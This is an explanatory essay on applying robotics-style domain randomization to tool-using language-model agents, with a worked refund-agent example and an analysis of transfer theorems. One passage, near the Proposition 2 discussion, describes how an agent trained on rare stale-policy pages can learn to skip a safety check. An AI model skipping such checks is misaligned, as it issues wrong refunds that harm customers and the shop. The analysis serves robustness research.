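# Where the domain randomization analogy breaks down for language-model agents

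## Domain randomization in robotics and the case for applying it to tool-using agents

Domain randomization is a method for training a machine-learning system in simulation so that it works in the real world. Engineers randomize the simulator's settings many times and train one system across all the resulting versions. Roboticists developed the method in the 2010s because real robots are slow and break easily, but simulated robots behave a little differently from real ones. Since 2025, researchers have been applying it to language models that use other software to look up records, change them and send messages on someone's behalf. For these models, the software takes the place of the physics. It may time out, return an error or return false information, and researchers hope that a model trained on many such failures will cope with the ones it meets in real use.

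### Policies, environments and agents

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The rule the system uses to choose actions is its policy, and one attempt at a task, from start to finish, is an episode. This setting is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) writes as (S, A, T, R, γ): the possible states of the environment, the available actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. If the system sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable. This is nearly always the case for robots, since a camera, for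 example, can't measure how heavy a block is.

Software developer Simon Willison defines a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is software that the model can operate, such as a database search or a payment system. Under the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name and a description of the inputs it accepts. A tool call is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The software runs the request and returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

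The same mathematics can describe a tool-using agent. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats language models as policies in Markov decision processes, and *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) spells out the correspondence. The hidden state contains what the user really wants, how each tool works internally and whether each service is working properly. The agent observes only the conversation, the list of tools and the results so far. Its policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), gives the probability of each next call aₜ after the history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) of observations and earlier calls, which the model reads as its prompt.

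### The robot hand

A policy trained in a simulator usually performs worse on a real robot. Da and colleagues define this sim-to-real gap as G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π), where ψₛ and ψᵣ are the same performance measure taken in simulation and in reality. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, describe tuning the simulator to match the robot as slow and error-prone, and tuning cannot help with effects that the simulator leaves out, such as wear. They instead trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from crude rendered images with random textures, lights and camera positions, reasoning that with enough variety in training, the real world might look to the model like "just another variation". The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic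 Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the simulator's physics instead of its appearance, and a real arm pushed objects to their targets about as well as the simulated one.

The idea has a compact formal statement. Let φ stand for all the settings that define one version of the environment, P(φ) for the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and J(π, φ) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment φ. Training then looks for the policy that does best on average over the draws:

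max over π of E[J(π, φ)], with φ drawn from P

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) gives the hypothesis behind domain randomization as P(φ_real) > 0, meaning that the real world lies in the support of the training distribution, the set of environments it can produce. This assumes that some choice of settings describes the real world, which is only roughly true for most simulators.

OpenAI's robot hand of 2018 shows what engineers do about this in practice. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy to control a five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand holds a block in its palm and must turn it to a requested orientation; each success brings a new request, and the score is the number of successes in a row before the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50. All training took place in simulation.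 The team knew the simulator to be rough: it turned the joints directly, where the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated every contact as one between rigid bodies. They randomized these physical settings:

| Setting | Variation |
|---|---|
| Object dimensions | multiplied by 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the object and the robot's links | multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
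| Joint damping | multiplied by 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Actuator force gain | multiplied by 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Joint limits | shifted by Gaussian noise of scale 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, each coordinate | shifted by Gaussian noise of scale 0.4 m/s² |

The simulator drew these values at the start of each episode and kept them fixed until it ended, so a heavy block stayed heavy and a policy with memory could adjust to it. The team also recorded a few minutes of finger movement on the real hand and tuned 264 parameter values until the simulated joints followed the recording. Many of the random ranges were centred on these fitted values, so randomization covered the error left after measurement.

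The team added crude disturbances to account for differences between the simulator and the real hand that no simulator setting controlled. At every time step, the simulator gave the block a random push with a probability between 0.1% and 10%, chosen at the start of each episode. Each actuator had a 50% chance of lagging by one step, about 80 milliseconds, for the whole episode. A simple model of backlash, the slack in a tendon-driven joint, altered commands before they reached the joints. Simulated fingertip markers occasionally froze for a second because the real motion-capture system sometimes lost track of a marker.

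To find out which additions mattered, the team trained five policies, four of them with some or all of the randomizations removed, and gave each policy ten trials on the physical hand. They interleaved the trials in case the hand's condition changed. The median was 13 consecutive rotations with all randomizations and 0 with none. It fell to 2 when the team removed either the physics randomization or the unmodeled effects, so the crude pushes and delays seem to have mattered about as much as the carefully centred physics ranges. Ten trials is a small sample, and the fully randomized policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50, but six of its trials beat the best score of 7 without physics randomization. The importance of observation noise is less certain. Removing it lowered the median only to 8.5, which the team attributed to the motion-capture system having very little noise.

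Randomization made training much slower. Learning the task without it took about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing, while reaching the same performance with all the randomizations took about 100 years, or 50 hours of computing. The policy still performed much worse on the robot, with a median of 13 rotations compared with 50 in simulation. Every trial stopped at 50, so the real difference may be more than 37.

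Some failures on the real hand came from things missing from the simulator. The edge of an object would catch in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. When the team tried a sphere instead of a block, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggested this may have been because they had not randomized any parameter for rolling.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, calls domain randomization the most established approach to visual differences between simulation and reality, and cites a proof that transfer can succeed when the training distribution covers reality well enough. Researchers are still refining the details. In robot-manipulation experiments, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that policies trained on clean simulated data generalized poorly and that randomizing every factor at once worked best. It also found that redrawing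 the background or the camera position at every frame, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by roughly 3 to 8 percent. Drawing once per episode is therefore a design choice, and engineers choose differently for different settings.

### A refund agent

The running example for software is an online shop's refund agent. It has four tools, which find an order, read the shop's refund policy, issue a refund and send an email. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on headphones that don't fit comfortably. The agent makes about ten tool calls to handle the request. It searches for the order, opens it, perhaps searches again because the customer has two accounts, reads the general policy and then the rule for electronics, checks the delivery date, issues the refund, checks the order again to confirm that the refund went through, and emails the customer.

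Researchers already use environments much like this one. The complaint about the headphones comes from a case study in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), whose retail agent has tools for orders, return rules and return requests. The retail part of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier example. A language model plays the customer, and the scorer compares the final state of the shop's database with the one correct outcome. Each tool in τ-bench is a Python function that always returns the same result for the same request and database state.

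Real services are less dependable. A fault here means any departure of a tool from its documented behaviour. If the order search times out, the fault is explicit, because the call visibly fails. It is transient if a retry succeeds and persistent if retrying does not help. Tool interfaces provide ways to report explicit faults. A proposal to clarify the Model Context Protocol lists one channel for protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, and another for results that carry an error flag, such as a failed request to an outside service.

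A silent fault produces a response that looks normal but is wrong, stale or incomplete. Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days, but the policy tool returns an old page that lists a 60-day limit. The call succeeds without an error, and the agent refunds an order that is 45 days old. A fault that does produce an error can also mislead the agent. If the refund tool moves the money and then times out, an agent that reasonably retries pays the customer twice.

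Tasks with more calls are more likely to encounter a fault. If each call had an independent 2% chance of a fault, about 18% of ten-call tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

### The proposal to treat agent robustness as a sim-to-real problem

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) argues that roboticists already know this problem, but that agent researchers treat robustness as entirely new and keep rediscovering gaps that robotics named long ago. The paper adopts the scheme from Da and colleagues' survey, which sorts the causes of the sim-to-real gap by the elements of the Markov decision process, and looks for the counterpart of each in agents. The last column of the table below applies the scheme to the refund agent.

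| Element | Gap in robotics | Gap in tool-using agents | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, partial or differently encoded sensor data | Typos, paraphrases, users writing in other languages | The customer mistypes the order number |
| Action | Simplified controls, delays, imprecise execution | Duplicate or overlapping tools | A second tool has the same name as the refund tool |
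| Transition | Wrong physical parameters | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data | The order search returns half a record |
| Reward | Simulated reward misses part of the real aim | Training ignores cost and delay; tools have misleading names or hidden fees | Training scores a slow, costly refund route as highly as a cheap one |

The transition row fits best. A tool that times out changes what follows from an action, as a slippery block does. The reward row fits less well. In robotics, a reward gap means the simulator scores the wrong thing, but several of the agent examples are misleading tool names, which are part of what the agent reads. Zhou and colleagues sort their own tests under the same four headings and place this metadata inside the agent's observation. The scheme is therefore useful as a checklist, but its categories overlap when applied to agents.

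Liu and colleagues examine one case in detail, using figures from an earlier study of multilingual tool calling. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. No tool departed from its documentation, so this is not a fault in the sense used here. Liu and colleagues would like to see other conditions randomized as well as faults. For training, they recommend remedies from robotics, including domain randomization, and a curriculum that raises the rate of timeouts and other noise as training goes on.

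There is a good case for this. The tools in τ-bench are as orderly as the hand's simulator was before it was randomized, but production software is less orderly. Zhou and colleagues tie each of their 22 types of perturbation to a reported bug or a documented failure. LangChain, a popular agent framework, sets no time limit on requests by default, so a slow tool can hang an agent forever. In another case, two tool servers registered tools under the same name and froze the software running the agent. Developers also can't easily train agents on the real systems, because a refund agent learning by trial and error would give out real money.

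Simulation can also be more accurate for software than for physics. A simulated timeout message can match a real one character for character, while a simulated finger contact only approximates a real one. Injecting the message takes little work, because the developer only has to intercept the tool's response and replace it. The learning algorithm needs little or no change. OpenAI trained the hand with Proximal Policy Optimization, and Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training agents, is an extension of it.

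Other researchers have reached the same diagnosis. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute weak performance in deployment to training with carefully written instructions and stable tools, and say they were inspired by the success of random perturbation in reinforcement learning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test based on that view in *AgentNoiseBench*. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained with tools that fail or return partial results. It scored higher on noisy tests than a version trained without those faults.

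The agreement comes from roughly two research groups, so it is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Hua Wei of Arizona State University co-authored the papers by Da and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues. The papers by Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues share several authors, some of whom work at Meituan. The paper by Liu and colleagues is a research agenda and contains no training experiment of its own. Liu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether larger models close these gaps without special training. They also say that the most important problems for benchmarks are representing gaps that occur together and balancing coverage against cost.

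Whether the robotics method carries over depends on three questions, the first of which is whether developers can sample software faults broadly enough. OpenAI's team varied a short list of physical quantities around measured values and used random pushes to cover much of the rest. A push is a fair substitute for many effects that a simulator omits, because those effects act on the block as forces. It is hard to name a similar substitute for software faults that nobody has listed.

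The second question is whether faults depend on the content of the task. A block's friction is the same whatever orientation the operator asks for. But a refund policy that wrongly allows 60 days instead of 30 causes a wrong refund only when the order is between 31 and 60 days old. A program that picked such faults at random, without looking at the order, would often pick harmless ones.

The third is what coverage claims developers can justify. A coverage claim is a statement about which faults, or what share of real faults, a training run or test applies to. OpenAI's team could run its policy on the real hand and count the rotations. A developer who has tested a refund agent only on injected faults has a success rate for those faults, and needs further argument to extend that result to the faults the shop's own systems will produce.

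## Checking the conditions under which domain randomization is proved to work

If a theorem guaranteed that a policy trained on enough random environments would work in the real one, a developer could make a strong coverage claim without testing every fault. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves theorems of this kind for training that uses no data from the real system. Its examples come from robotics, but the theorems apply to any system that meets their conditions, including an agent with faulty tools.

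### The setting of the theorems

The simulator is a set U of Markov decision processes that share the same states, actions, rewards, starting state and episode length H, and differ only in their transition functions. Each one represents a choice of hidden settings, such as a friction coefficient. The real environment, m*, is a member of U, but nobody knows which. For the refund agent, a small U might contain one environment in which the order search works and one in which it always times out.

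As with the robot hand, each draw lasts for a whole episode, and every member of U is equally likely. The policy doesn't learn which one it got, but it can use everything that has happened so far in the episode. Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that training finds the history-dependent policy that is best on average:

π_DR = the policy with the highest average of J(π, m) over all m in U

As before, J(π, m) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment m. Memory matters because the policy can't observe which environment it is in. A policy with memory can change its approach after the order search times out twice, while one without memory has to act the same way every time it is in the same state.

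The theorems bound the sim-to-real gap, which they define as

Gap(π) = J(π*, m*) − J(π, m*)

where π* is the best policy for someone who knows the real environment. Unlike the gap defined by Da and colleagues, this one compares two policies in the real environment. A policy that does equally badly in simulation and in reality has no gap under their definition and a large one under this one.

Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed H, the number of steps in an episode. A useful bound on the gap has to grow more slowly than H. If the gap is √H, for instance, the average loss per step is 10% of the maximum reward in an episode of 100 steps and 1% in an episode of 10,000.

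### What the theorems say

In the bounds, M is the number of environments in a finite set and S is the number of states. D is the diameter, which means that in every environment, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. δ measures how easily the policy can tell environments apart. For every pair of environments, there must be some state and action after which the next-state probabilities differ by at least δ in total. O(x) means at most a constant times x, and Ω(x) means at least a constant times x.

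| Result | Conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | M environments that the policy can tell apart; finite D | O(D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴) |
| Theorem 2 | Any M environments; finite D | O(D √(M³ H log(MH))) |
| Theorem 3 | Finite D; at least 100 environments and long episodes | For any policy, some set gives Ω(√(DMH)) |
| Theorem 4 | Infinitely many environments; finite D; smoothness near the real one | O(D √(d H log(H·N)) / ν + Lε) |
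| Proposition 1 | No limit on D | Can be Ω(H) |
| Proposition 2 | Large set without smoothness | Can be Ω(H) |

It is hard to work out what the best-on-average policy does, so the proofs construct a simpler policy, bound how far it falls short of the optimum, and show that the trained policy can't be much worse. For Theorem 1, the simpler policy picks two candidate environments, goes to the state and action where they differ most, and repeats the action until it can discard the less likely candidate. It does this until one candidate is left, then follows the best policy for that environment. The search takes a nearly fixed number of steps, so the reward lost to it barely grows with the episode length, H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened this bound, reducing its dependence on H from log³ to log.

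The search can fail when two environments are nearly identical, since telling them apart may take longer than the episode lasts. The simpler policy used for Theorem 2 acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment it hasn't ruled out. It rules that environment out once the results differ too much from what would be expected there. If they never differ that much, acting on a wrong guess has lost little reward. Theorem 3 shows that growth with √H is unavoidable in general, but it leaves a wide range for the effect of M. At M = 100, the factor involving M is 1,000 in the upper bound and 10 in the lower bound, ignoring logarithms.

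Theorem 4 extends the result to continuous settings, such as friction. ν is the probability that training draws an environment within distance ε of the real one, and L limits how fast the policy's total reward changes within that neighbourhood. The eluder dimension d and covering number N measure how complicated the set is.

### Missing environments

All four theorems assume that the real environment belongs to the set. Robot simulators often violate this assumption. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) describes a case in which training sampled masses between 0.5 and 1.5 while the true mass was 2.0, so training could never produce the real system. An engineer can fix that by widening the range. Friction, backlash, delays and contacts that the simulator doesn't model are harder to fix, because no choice of mass or length will reproduce them. Methods that widen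 the ranges automatically have the same limit because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, they adjust only the parameters that someone chose to randomize.

An unlisted software fault is like the screw hole that caught the edges of objects in OpenAI's robot hand. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) reports such a fault in a production service, which silently changed its output from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. If developers had listed timeouts, error codes and missing fields, even the maximum settings for all three would not have produced this change. Zhou and colleagues claim only that randomization makes the target environment less likely to fall outside the training support, which is a more modest claim than the theorems make.

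Fickinger and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Let Δ be the largest difference between the next-state probabilities of two environments over all states and actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that a policy's expected total reward differs by at most H²Δ between the two. Applying this once to the trained policy and once to the ideal one gives a bound for a real environment outside the set:

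gap in the real environment ≤ gap in the nearest listed environment + 2H²Δ

The paper's own version, for a distribution fitted to data, has a 4 in place of the 2, but the proof supports the 2. Suppose an unlisted fault strikes 2% of calls at random and an episode has ten calls. The penalty is 2 × 100 × 0.02 = 4, out of a possible total reward of 10. This guarantee is weak, but it rules out complete failure if the first term is small. The switch from percentages to decimals changes the response every time, so Δ is 1 and the penalty is 200, which is more than the total possible reward and so guarantees nothing. The theory is therefore useful when omissions are rare and random and tasks are short, but not when an unlisted fault is persistent.

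Silent faults also break the theorems' assumption that the policy sees the full state and that only the identity of the environment is hidden. If the refund-policy tool returns an old page, the agent sees a 60-day limit when the true limit is 30 days. Treating "the limit is 30 days and the page is stale" and "the limit is 60 days and the page is correct" as two environments would not by itself fix this, because both produce the same page and differ only in which refunds are right. A deployed agent receives no reward signal, so it can't tell the two apart, however much it remembers, unless another tool shows the true limit. Real robots also fall outside the theorems here, because they have hidden states too, such as when a motion-capture marker freezes.

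### Irreversible actions

The limit on D means that the agent can recover from anything. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this assumption natural and point out that a robot arm can return to an earlier position in constant time. The assumption is less natural for a robot hand that can drop its block, which ended the attempt in OpenAI's experiment. Software agents face irreversible steps in ordinary work, such as sending emails, paying refunds and deleting records. Someone at the shop may be able to recover the money or restore a backup, but D depends on what the agent can do with its own tools.

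In the failure case in Proposition 1, the agent starts with M possible actions. In each environment, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the others lead to states that give no reward. The agent can never leave either kind of state. It cannot tell which environment it is in before choosing, so the best it can do is guess, and it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/M. Suppose the shop has ten payment routes, only one of them still reaches customers, and the agent has no tool for finding out which. It will lose the money in nine cases out of ten however long it trains.

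The gap in this example depends on both the irreversible action and the lack of warning. If the agent could look up the status of each payment route first, it would choose correctly and the gap would disappear. Proposition 1 shows only that domain randomization fails for some sets with irreversible actions, and many practical cases are milder. For example, an agent can avoid the double refund after a timeout by checking the order before it retries. Developers can therefore move a tool set closer to the theorem's conditions by adding read-only checks, a trial mode, or a period in which the agent can cancel a payment.

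Where no such check exists, the agent can ask for help instead. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from nearly the same example, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and let the agent ask a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike anything it has seen before. They prove that the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks.

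The bound holds only if the agent can judge how similar two situations are and transfer what it knows between them. The bound on total loss grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is time and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions the exponent is about 0.95, so the bound on average loss falls very slowly. A customer's case described in text may need many more dimensions than that.

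Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, let the policy stop instead. Their method learns from an expert's recorded actions in the training environment and from recordings in the real environment that show the states the expert reached but not its actions. It keeps a small group of policies that all fit the training records and continues only while they agree on the next action. The resulting policy is guaranteed to stop rarely in the training environment and to do about as well as the expert in the real one until it stops, however much the transitions differ between the two.

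For the refund agent, stopping would mean passing the case to a person, and the shop's records of cases handled by staff might supply the recordings. The guarantee covers only the costs before the handover, so it doesn't ensure that the customer gets an answer quickly. It also requires data from the real system, which the original domain randomization does not.

### Discrete faults

Theorem 4 needs environments near the real one to give similar rewards. As Fickinger and colleagues point out, the relevant changes are those in the physical parameters. A slightly heavier block or slightly lower friction usually shifts the probabilities only a little, so the condition suits robots fairly well. This holds even though contact is abrupt, and a tiny difference in a finger's position can decide whether it touches a block at all.

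Many software changes are discrete. If a service renames the field "order_id" to "id", a call using the old name may go from working to failing. But some tool settings are continuous. Raising the rate of random timeouts from 2% to 3%, or slightly raising the share of records missing from a search, should change an agent's success rate only a little.

Theorem 2 covers any finite set of environments, however different its members are, so domain randomization doesn't fail for software just because faults are discrete. The environment with the renamed field can be one more member of the set. Theorem 4 also allows discrete faults. If the distance between any two different environments is set at 1, the only environment near the real one is the real one itself, and smoothness holds automatically. Training then has to draw exactly that environment with positive probability, which it does if the set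 includes the environment with that fault.

Software poses different problems because some faults are missing from the list, some actions are irreversible, and the listed faults can combine in a very large number of ways.

### What the number of environments does to the bound

The effect of that number comes from Lemma 1, a short argument used to prove the upper bounds. For a finite set, the lemma needs no limit on D and no minimum episode length, so it applies to agents more easily than the theorems do. Suppose some policy has a gap of at most C in every environment.

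1. Its average gap over the M environments is then at most C.
2. The trained policy has the best possible average reward, so its average gap is also at most C.
3. No gap is negative. In the worst case, the trained policy's whole loss falls in the real environment, where the gap is at most M × C.

Suppose the refund agent could follow a simple rule, such as retrying once and then passing the case to a person. Suppose also that in each of ten environments, including the real one, this rule's task completion rate is at most 1 percentage point below the ideal policy's. Lemma 1 then guarantees that a perfectly trained agent's completion rate is within 10 points of the ideal in each environment.

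When training draws some environments more often than others, M becomes 1 divided by the probability of drawing the real one, by the same argument. For continuous settings, the probability is instead that of drawing an environment near the real one, and an added term, Lε, accounts for the difference between the two. The table gives the factor for several cases, assuming independent, uniform draws and a real environment away from the edges of the ranges.

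| What training randomizes | Chance of drawing the real environment, or one near it | C multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Three continuous settings, neighbourhood one fifth of each range | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 125 |
| Seven continuous settings, same neighbourhood | 0.2⁷ = 0.0000128 | 78,125 |
| Ten on/off faults in any combination | 1/2¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| Ten faults, at most one per episode | 1/11 | 11 |
| Any set that omits the real fault | 0 | No bound |

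A factor of 1,024 turns the 1-point loss in the example into a bound of 1,024 points, which is useless because an agent can't lose more than 100. Allowing at most one fault per episode reduces the factor to 11, but then training never produces two faults together, so the bound doesn't cover episodes with two.

If imperfect training leaves the policy's average reward η below the best possible, the bound rises to M × (C + η). With 1,024 environments, an average shortfall of 0.1 percentage points could mean a loss of 100 points in the environment where the policy is deployed.

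By this count, robots do no better than software. The table of randomized settings for OpenAI's robot hand had seven rows. Even if each row stood for a single number, a neighbourhood of one fifth would give a factor of 5^7, or 78,125. The hand still worked, probably because the worst case in step 3 is very unlikely for physical settings. A grip that works at one level of friction tends to work over a wide range, so the useful neighbourhood is much larger than one fifth. Some software faults are similar, since retrying handles brief timeouts in all four of the refund agent's tools, but no such general habit helps when a field has changed from percentages to decimals.

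Proposition 2 shows that the worst case occurs in some sets of environments. The agent chooses repeatedly between a safe action, which always gives a reward of ½, and a risky one. With episodes of 100 steps, the construction uses 405 environments. The risky action gives a reward of 1 in one of them and less than ¼ in the other 404. Trying it once loses more than ¼ in each of those 404 environments, more than 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the risky action, and it loses half of the possible reward in the one environment where that action is better.

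An agent can learn to skip a safety check in the same way. Suppose comparing the refund policy with a second source takes a little time in every episode and helps only when the page is stale. If training makes the page stale in one episode out of 405, skipping the comparison may well give the best average result. If the page were stale often enough, making the comparison would be better. The probabilities developers choose therefore affect what the agent learns as well as what they can prove about it.

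Averages can also hide breaches of a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) shows that a robot policy can meet such a limit on average across simulators and still exceed it on the real system. An agent that issues wrong refunds in 10% of cases in one environment and none in nine others would meet an average limit of 1%. If that one environment is the shop's own, the agent will exceed the limit tenfold there.

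### What Theorem 2 guarantees in practice

Even where its conditions hold, Theorem 2 says little about episodes of ordinary length. Take five environments, a diameter of 1, which is as small as it can be, and 100 steps. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound is

1 × √(5³ × 100 × ln 500) ≈ 279

The gap can't exceed 100 anyway, so the theorem adds nothing. The bound first falls below the maximum possible gap at about 1,075 steps and reaches 10% of it at about 171,000. For a robot hand that acts every 80 milliseconds, that is nearly four hours in a single episode. Real robots also have larger diameters and far more than five possible settings, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee for few of them either. It is more useful as an explanation of why randomization and memory can work together than as a test for particular machines.

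A bound that grows with √H is also uninformative for most tool-use tasks. These tasks give a single reward at the end, for success or failure, so the total can't exceed 1 however many calls the agent makes. Lemma 1 still applies, because it holds whether C measures total reward or the chance of success.

One advantage of software is that persistent, explicit faults are easier cases for Theorem 1 than most physical differences. The theorem's bound contains 1/δ⁴, so it grows quickly when environments are hard to tell apart. Two similar levels of friction might give a δ of 0.1, which makes this factor 10,000. If a tool always returns an error in one environment and never in another, δ is 2, its largest possible value, and the factor is 1/16.

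### Fitting the distribution to real data

The bound in Lemma 1 depends on how often training draws an environment close to the real one, so engineers can improve it by measuring the real environment first. OpenAI's team did this informally when it centred many of its randomization ranges on values fitted to the real robot hand. Theory published since 2025 gives more detail on how to do this well.

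*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) studies a simple class of systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. The engineer runs N experiments, estimates the system's parameters and works out a region that probably contains the true ones. The engineer can then trust the estimate completely or prepare for the worst case in the region. Domain randomization is a middle option that optimizes the average over the region. The paper proves that with enough data, domain randomization's excess cost falls at the best possible rate, the same rate as when trusting the estimate. Preparing for the worst case is less efficient in the long run but can work with less data.

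The proof also shows that a wider sampling distribution raises the bound on excess cost, so the sampling region should shrink as data comes in. These results don't extend far beyond their simple linear setting, though, and a tool that returns either a customer record or an error message is very different from a linear system. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) adds an algorithm that keeps the system stable at every step of the optimization, but leaves nonlinear systems and guarantees for limited data to future work.

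Fickinger and colleagues' work is more general. In what they call offline domain randomization, the engineer starts with recorded transitions from the real system, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The engineer then chooses the distribution over simulator settings that makes those records most likely, and trains the policy on settings drawn from it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the fitted distribution converges to the true settings, eventually putting more than half of its probability within any chosen distance of them. In Lemma 1, this would bring the factor below 2, whatever the number of environments. However, the theorems apply in the limit and don't establish how much data a particular system needs.

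For an agent, the counterpart of those recordings would be production logs that contain every tool call and its response, and a developer could check the proof's conditions against them. One condition is that the simulator could have produced every recorded transition with at least some minimum probability. A response of 0.75 would violate this condition if every listed environment returns 75. A developer who finds a response that no listed fault can explain has found a gap in the list. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* describes a similar check, in which a monitoring agent reviewed logged inputs and outputs in batches and noticed the change to decimals because the distribution of values had shifted.

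Another condition is that the data can distinguish the true settings from all others. When it can't, the fit converges only to the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. Production logs often fail this condition when faults are silent. A log shows that the policy tool returned a 60-day limit, but not whether the limit was right. To find out, the shop would have to compare logged responses with a reliable copy of its policy, or trace disputed refunds back to the calls that caused them.

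The proof also assumes that the real system has one fixed set of true settings. That is reasonable for a robot over a short period, but a shop's tools may work on Monday, time out on Tuesday and return old pages on Wednesday. The fitted distribution should therefore stay spread over the faults that occur, not collapse to a single point. The fitting method also scores each recorded transition separately, so it can't distinguish a fault that affects one call in ten at random from one that affects every call in one episode out of ten. An agent should respond differently to these faults, so developers would need to fit whole episodes instead.

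Public data of this kind is scarce, and the closest substitute so far comes from bug reports. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. They used a language model to sort the threads by the type and duration of the failure. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads and agreed closely with each other. The team then used the resulting frequencies to set the probabilities with which their software injects faults into an agent's tool calls.

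In this profile, 91.3% of faults are permanent, 8.0% come and go, and 0.75% are transient. Iannillo and colleagues say that the profile matches the mix of reported failures, not the rate at which tools fail in operation, and that bug reports over-represent persistent problems. People rarely report a timeout that disappeared on retry, and they can't report a wrong answer they never noticed. Developers who trained with these frequencies would draw a transient fault in about one in 133 faulty cases. If transient faults are common in their own systems, Lemma 1 gives a much weaker guarantee for those faults than it would if training were split evenly between the three kinds.

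## Listing what can vary: parameter ranges for robots, fault types for software

Developers need a list of what can go wrong before they can decide how often each fault should occur in training. Robot engineers need such a list too, but most of its entries are numbers, and since 2019 they have had a method that finds suitable ranges for those numbers automatically.

### Automatic domain randomization

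For the 2018 robot hand, OpenAI's team chose the parameter ranges itself and kept them fixed during training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes the team's next method, automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

A set of d numbers defines each simulated environment. The simulator draws each number independently, and every value between its lower limit Lᵢ and its upper limit Hᵢ is equally likely. When training starts, both limits equal a value calibrated on the real robot, so there is only one environment. The software then adjusts the limits by repeating three steps:

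1. Pick one setting at random, such as friction, and one of its two limits.
2. Fix friction exactly at that limit, draw all the other settings as usual, run the policy for an episode and record the number of successes.
3. Once there are enough results for that limit, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the limit outward by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold, move the limit inward.

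These boundary tests take up a fixed share of the episodes. In the rest, the simulator draws every setting from its current range, and the policy learns from both kinds of episode. The team measured the breadth of the ranges by their entropy:

entropy = (1/d) × Σ log(Hᵢ − Lᵢ)

The measure of breadth is the average natural logarithm of the range widths, so doubling every range adds about 0.69. To test whether broader ranges helped, the team returned to the 2018 block task and gave each policy ten trials on the real hand. As before, a trial ended if it reached 50 successes.

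| Policy | Entropy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | – | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, rerun | – | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, fixed ranges from 2018 | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
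| Automatic ranges, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic ranges, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

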